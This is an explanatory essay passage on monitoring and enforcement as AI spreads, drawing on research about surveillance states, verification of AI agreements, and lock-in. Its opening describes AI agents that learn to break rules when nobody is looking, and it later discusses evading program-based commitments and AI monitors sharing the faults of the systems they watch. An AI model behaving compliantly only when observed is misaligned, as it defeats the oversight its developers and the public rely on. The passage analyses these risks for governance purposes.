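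Hadfield's group separates an agent's ability to predict punishment from its willingness to follow rules when punishment is unlikely. An agent with only the ability to predict punishment would be like the offender in Becker's model, but better at estimating the probability of punishment. Training agents to avoid penalties could therefore teach them to break rules when nobody is looking. The group measures willingness by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the community's norms. To calculate this outside a simulation, someone would have to detect the acts that went unpunished.

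### Promises that a program keeps

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the company controlled the promise. A computer program might make some commitments harder to escape. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. If both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat", both cooperate. A player who changes the program to cheat makes the other program cheat too, so neither gains by changing it. This works even if the players never meet again and have no reputation.

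Two AI companies might use this idea by giving a program control of a deposit, or of the access keys to their data centres. The program would allow each company's next training run only if it received evidence that the other had kept to an agreed limit, so neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions.

But Tennenholtz assumed that each player sees the program that will actually run. A company could display one program and use another, or have a second data centre that the program doesn't control. Reading a modern AI model's parameters doesn't reveal how the model will behave, so the program that decides would have to be much simpler than the AI it governs. Verifying the chips could help, although current methods are unlikely to stop a determined state.

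Binding commitments also make mistakes more harmful. If an automatic penalty has a 1% chance of triggering by mistake each month, the chance of at least one mistake in five years is about 45%. The parties could let people cancel mistaken penalties, but those people might also let a real offender off. An independent panel might be an acceptable compromise for a $5 billion deposit, but few governments would accept the same risk for a program that could retaliate with weapons.

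### More conduct to watch

AI may also increase the number of events that need monitoring. An agent can send thousands of messages or place thousands of orders in the time a person takes to handle one. But computing power for monitoring can grow with this activity. For example, if checking an action always takes 2% of the computing needed to perform it, a company can add monitors as it adds agents.

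Human judgement can't grow so easily. If the million monitored events became a billion, with the same rates of error and violation, there would be about a million alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take more than 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Cutting the false-alarm rate a thousandfold would bring false alarms back to about 1,000, but reviewers would still have about 9,900 genuine alarms to deal with. Without enough reviewers, developers would have to leave most alarms to another AI system, which may share the first one's faults.

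Agents could reduce this burden by monitoring their own trading partners, because the total amount of observation would then grow with the number of agents. Hadfield and her collaborators also want agents to refuse to deal with known rule-breakers, as people sometimes do. They warn that if agents replace human customers and suppliers but don't refuse such deals, people will have less reason to follow the rules. But refusing brings back the second-order free-rider problem, since each refusal may cost an agent's owner a profitable sale. The owner would do better to switch the refusals off and let other people's agents punish rule-breakers.

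## Who controls a strong monitor

If the owners of AI agents leave enforcement to others, governments may take over and use AI for most of the monitoring. A government could use the same system to stop dangerous training runs or to find its critics. Face recognition software, for example, can identify protesters as well as burglars. In Vilela Mendes and Aguirre's simulation, the authorities ended shirking but then ruined the group, because nobody could limit how many authorities there were or how large a share they took.

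### Rulers who could not see the harvest

The political scientist David Stasavage argues that rulers' ignorance encouraged early forms of democracy. A ruler who couldn't tell how much a district had produced might demand too little and lose revenue, or demand too much and drive the farmers away. The farmers knew how much they had produced, so he gave them a say in government through a council in return for their cooperation.

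In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) tested this idea on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. They reasoned that harvests would be harder to estimate where the land's suitability for farming varied a lot over short distances, and they found that councils were more common in such places. They also found signs that a bureaucracy could replace a council, presumably because officials who survey the land give a ruler information he would otherwise have to bargain for. In China and the Islamic world, autocracy with a central bureaucracy was the norm for centuries, according to a Diplomacy and Commerce review of Stasavage's book on the subject. By Stasavage's estimates, Chinese emperors of the eleventh century collected around a tenth of what their subjects produced, while English and French kings in about 1300 collected around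 a hundredth.

Rulers may also share power for other reasons. *The Origins of Political Institutions* considers one called time inconsistency. A ruler who wants farmers to dig canals may promise them part of the larger harvest, but once the canals exist, he gains by breaking his promise. Giving the farmers political power makes the promise more believable, so a ruler might need a council even if he could observe the whole harvest.

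*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri, 2012) found that outside Europe, the development of states before colonisation hindered later democracy. This seems to support Stasavage, but Hariri attributes it to local states limiting colonisation and therefore the spread of European institutions and ideas.

A government can also know a great deal about its citizens and remain democratic. Third parties report about 95% of income to the Danish tax authority, and Denmark is one of the most democratic countries. Stasavage argues that a parliament could keep a bureaucracy under control if the parliament was well established before the ruler acquired the bureaucracy, as in England. Denmark doesn't fit this explanation well, since its kings ruled absolutely, with a capable bureaucracy, for most of the two centuries before its constitution of 1849.

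### One informer for every 89 people

In the past, a government needed a great many people to watch everyone. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had around 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Together they made up about one person in 75. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, gives a higher figure of about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens.

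Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Officers had to choose each one and meet them regularly. The regime used the information to arrest opponents, keep students out of university and block promotions, and critics' relatives often suffered too.

Some of the damage outlasted the regime. The Stasi's district offices chose their own methods, although Berlin set nearly all other policy. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have very different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of raising informer density by one standard deviation, which was more than a third of the average density. After reunification, people from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and earned €84 a month less. The version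 they published in 2021 also reports a lasting loss of trust.

It is unclear how far anyone controlled the Stasi. It called itself the ruling party's "shield and sword", but according to accounts that Lichter and colleagues cite, the party's leadership had no control over it from the mid-1950s. The Stasi also could not save the regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi knew a lot about the opposition, but this knowledge was of little use once officials were unwilling to order a massacre.

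Software could do much of the Stasi's work with far fewer people. Suppose that in a country of 16.8 million, roughly East Germany's population, everyone spends ten minutes a day on the phone. With two people on each call, that is 1.4 million hours of conversation a day. Listening to all of it would take 175,000 people working eight hours every day, about twice the Stasi's staff. If software could transcribe and screen an hour of speech for 10 cents, the same job would cost $140,000 a day. The software would raise many false alarms, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people may not mind. With fewer employees, the government would also have fewer people who might refuse an order or tell the public about it.

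### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues investigated whether AI helps an autocratic government stay in control. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of government contracts for facial recognition. One contract, for a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

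The researchers found that unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more unrest might have bought more anyway, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was then between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

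It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because unrest had prompted many of the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather made it more likely. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where security agencies had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together halved the effect. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside security.

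A year after buying the technology, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Two years after their first contract from a place with recent unrest, the companies that sold it had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, and they were three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy similar systems without developing them.

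The earlier purchases, unlike the weather, were not effectively random, so other differences between prefectures may explain part of the result. The simplest estimate of the reduction in unrest also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although estimates that account for population meet it. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But the effect was similar for protests, demands and threats, and the demands included requests for material aid, so the technology seems to have suppressed ordinary complaints as well as threats.

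### When too little monitoring could be fatal

Some people think the world may need pervasive monitoring despite these dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments become much better at preventive policing and global governance. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument, describes a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current, and where people would rediscover the method even if they forgot it.

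The threat of punishment would do little to prevent such attacks, because the deterrence condition doesn't apply to someone who is willing to die. Suppose 80 of the world's eight billion people want to use the bomb whatever happens to them. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.87% chance of stopping each one. Bostrom therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious.

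Policing individuals would not be enough if states could also cause such a disaster, so Bostrom argues for effective global governance as well. According to The Next Web (2019), he also considers restricting technology and ensuring that no large population has the usual wide range of human motives. Bostrom calls his case for more surveillance *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it.

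The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. That is a weak basis for a surveillance state, which would do harm from the start even if the dangerous technology never appeared. It might also fail to protect people from its own officials, who could develop the technology themselves.

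Bostrom's argument may become more relevant to AI as training gets cheaper, because governments will then have a reason to watch much smaller users unless they have prepared other defences.

### When too much monitoring could be permanent

A monitor strong enough to prevent every such attack might also be impossible to remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce its rules for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They use AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

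Human institutions change partly because founders die and their successors want different things. AI systems could store the founders' goals without error and keep copies in many places. If one system's goals drifted, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original or let several systems vote. If each of 11 systems independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 0.03%. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces would also have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

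Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, but they don't claim it is likely. They assume that developers will learn to give AI systems reliable goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Voting also wouldn't correct mistakes that AI models tend to share. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar institution, in which an AGI has a constitution and the power to enforce it, but doesn't express much confidence that anyone will create one.

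A permanent institution could do good by preserving democracy or enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. But the people who set it up would have to choose the right rules, or leave later generations a way to change them. A monitor could also do serious harm without lasting millions of years, for example by keeping a brutal government in power for an extra 50 years.

### Limiting what a monitor can do

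Current proposals for verifying AI agreements would cover only sites with thousands of chips, not people's own computers. But large data centres also process private conversations, so equipment that records everything inside them could reveal a great deal about ordinary people. Governments may also find new uses for the information. When Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in 2020, the government said it would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes.

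Another safeguard is to limit what the monitor reveals. Andrew Trask and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that give only agreed information to agreed people for agreed purposes. The AI inspector that answers one question and erases everything else would be an example. This protects whatever the question doesn't cover, but even a one-word answer can do harm if the question is whether someone attended a protest. Whoever can change the question without anyone else's consent effectively controls the monitor.

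Cryptography can ensure that a system acts only when several parties consent. For example, a system might shut down a data centre only if three of five key holders approve. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. Requiring all five to approve would reduce the risk of a corrupt decision to 0.001%, but a single holder could then protect a guilty ally by refusing approval, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can by using their veto.

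These figures are far too optimistic if one government appoints or can threaten all five holders. Honest holders may also approve requests too readily. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications. The government had revised or withdrawn some of the weaker ones, but the judges usually heard only the government's side. Three separate oversight bodies also failed to stop Robodebt. The keys protect people only from penalties that require a key, so if the monitor reveals who criticised the government, ordinary police can still arrest them.

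That is a reason to keep the monitor separate from the enforcer, as the IAEA is separate from the Security Council. But governments can end that separation in an emergency. American law required the Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential until Congress suspended the protection in 1942. The following year, the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC, as William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported in 2007. A monitor that never collects names, or deletes them quickly, protects people better than one that promises not to share them. Another drawback of separation is that an enforcer may ignore a monitor with no power of its own, as most governments ignore UNEP's methane alerts.

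The companies and governments to be monitored have the most influence over a monitor's rules before it exists, because it will be hard to install the equipment without their help. That is the best time to settle who can block a sanction, dismiss the operators or switch the system off. Those being monitored could keep some of this influence by making the monitor's authority expire every few years unless they renew it. This would work only if the operators couldn't keep the system running on their own.
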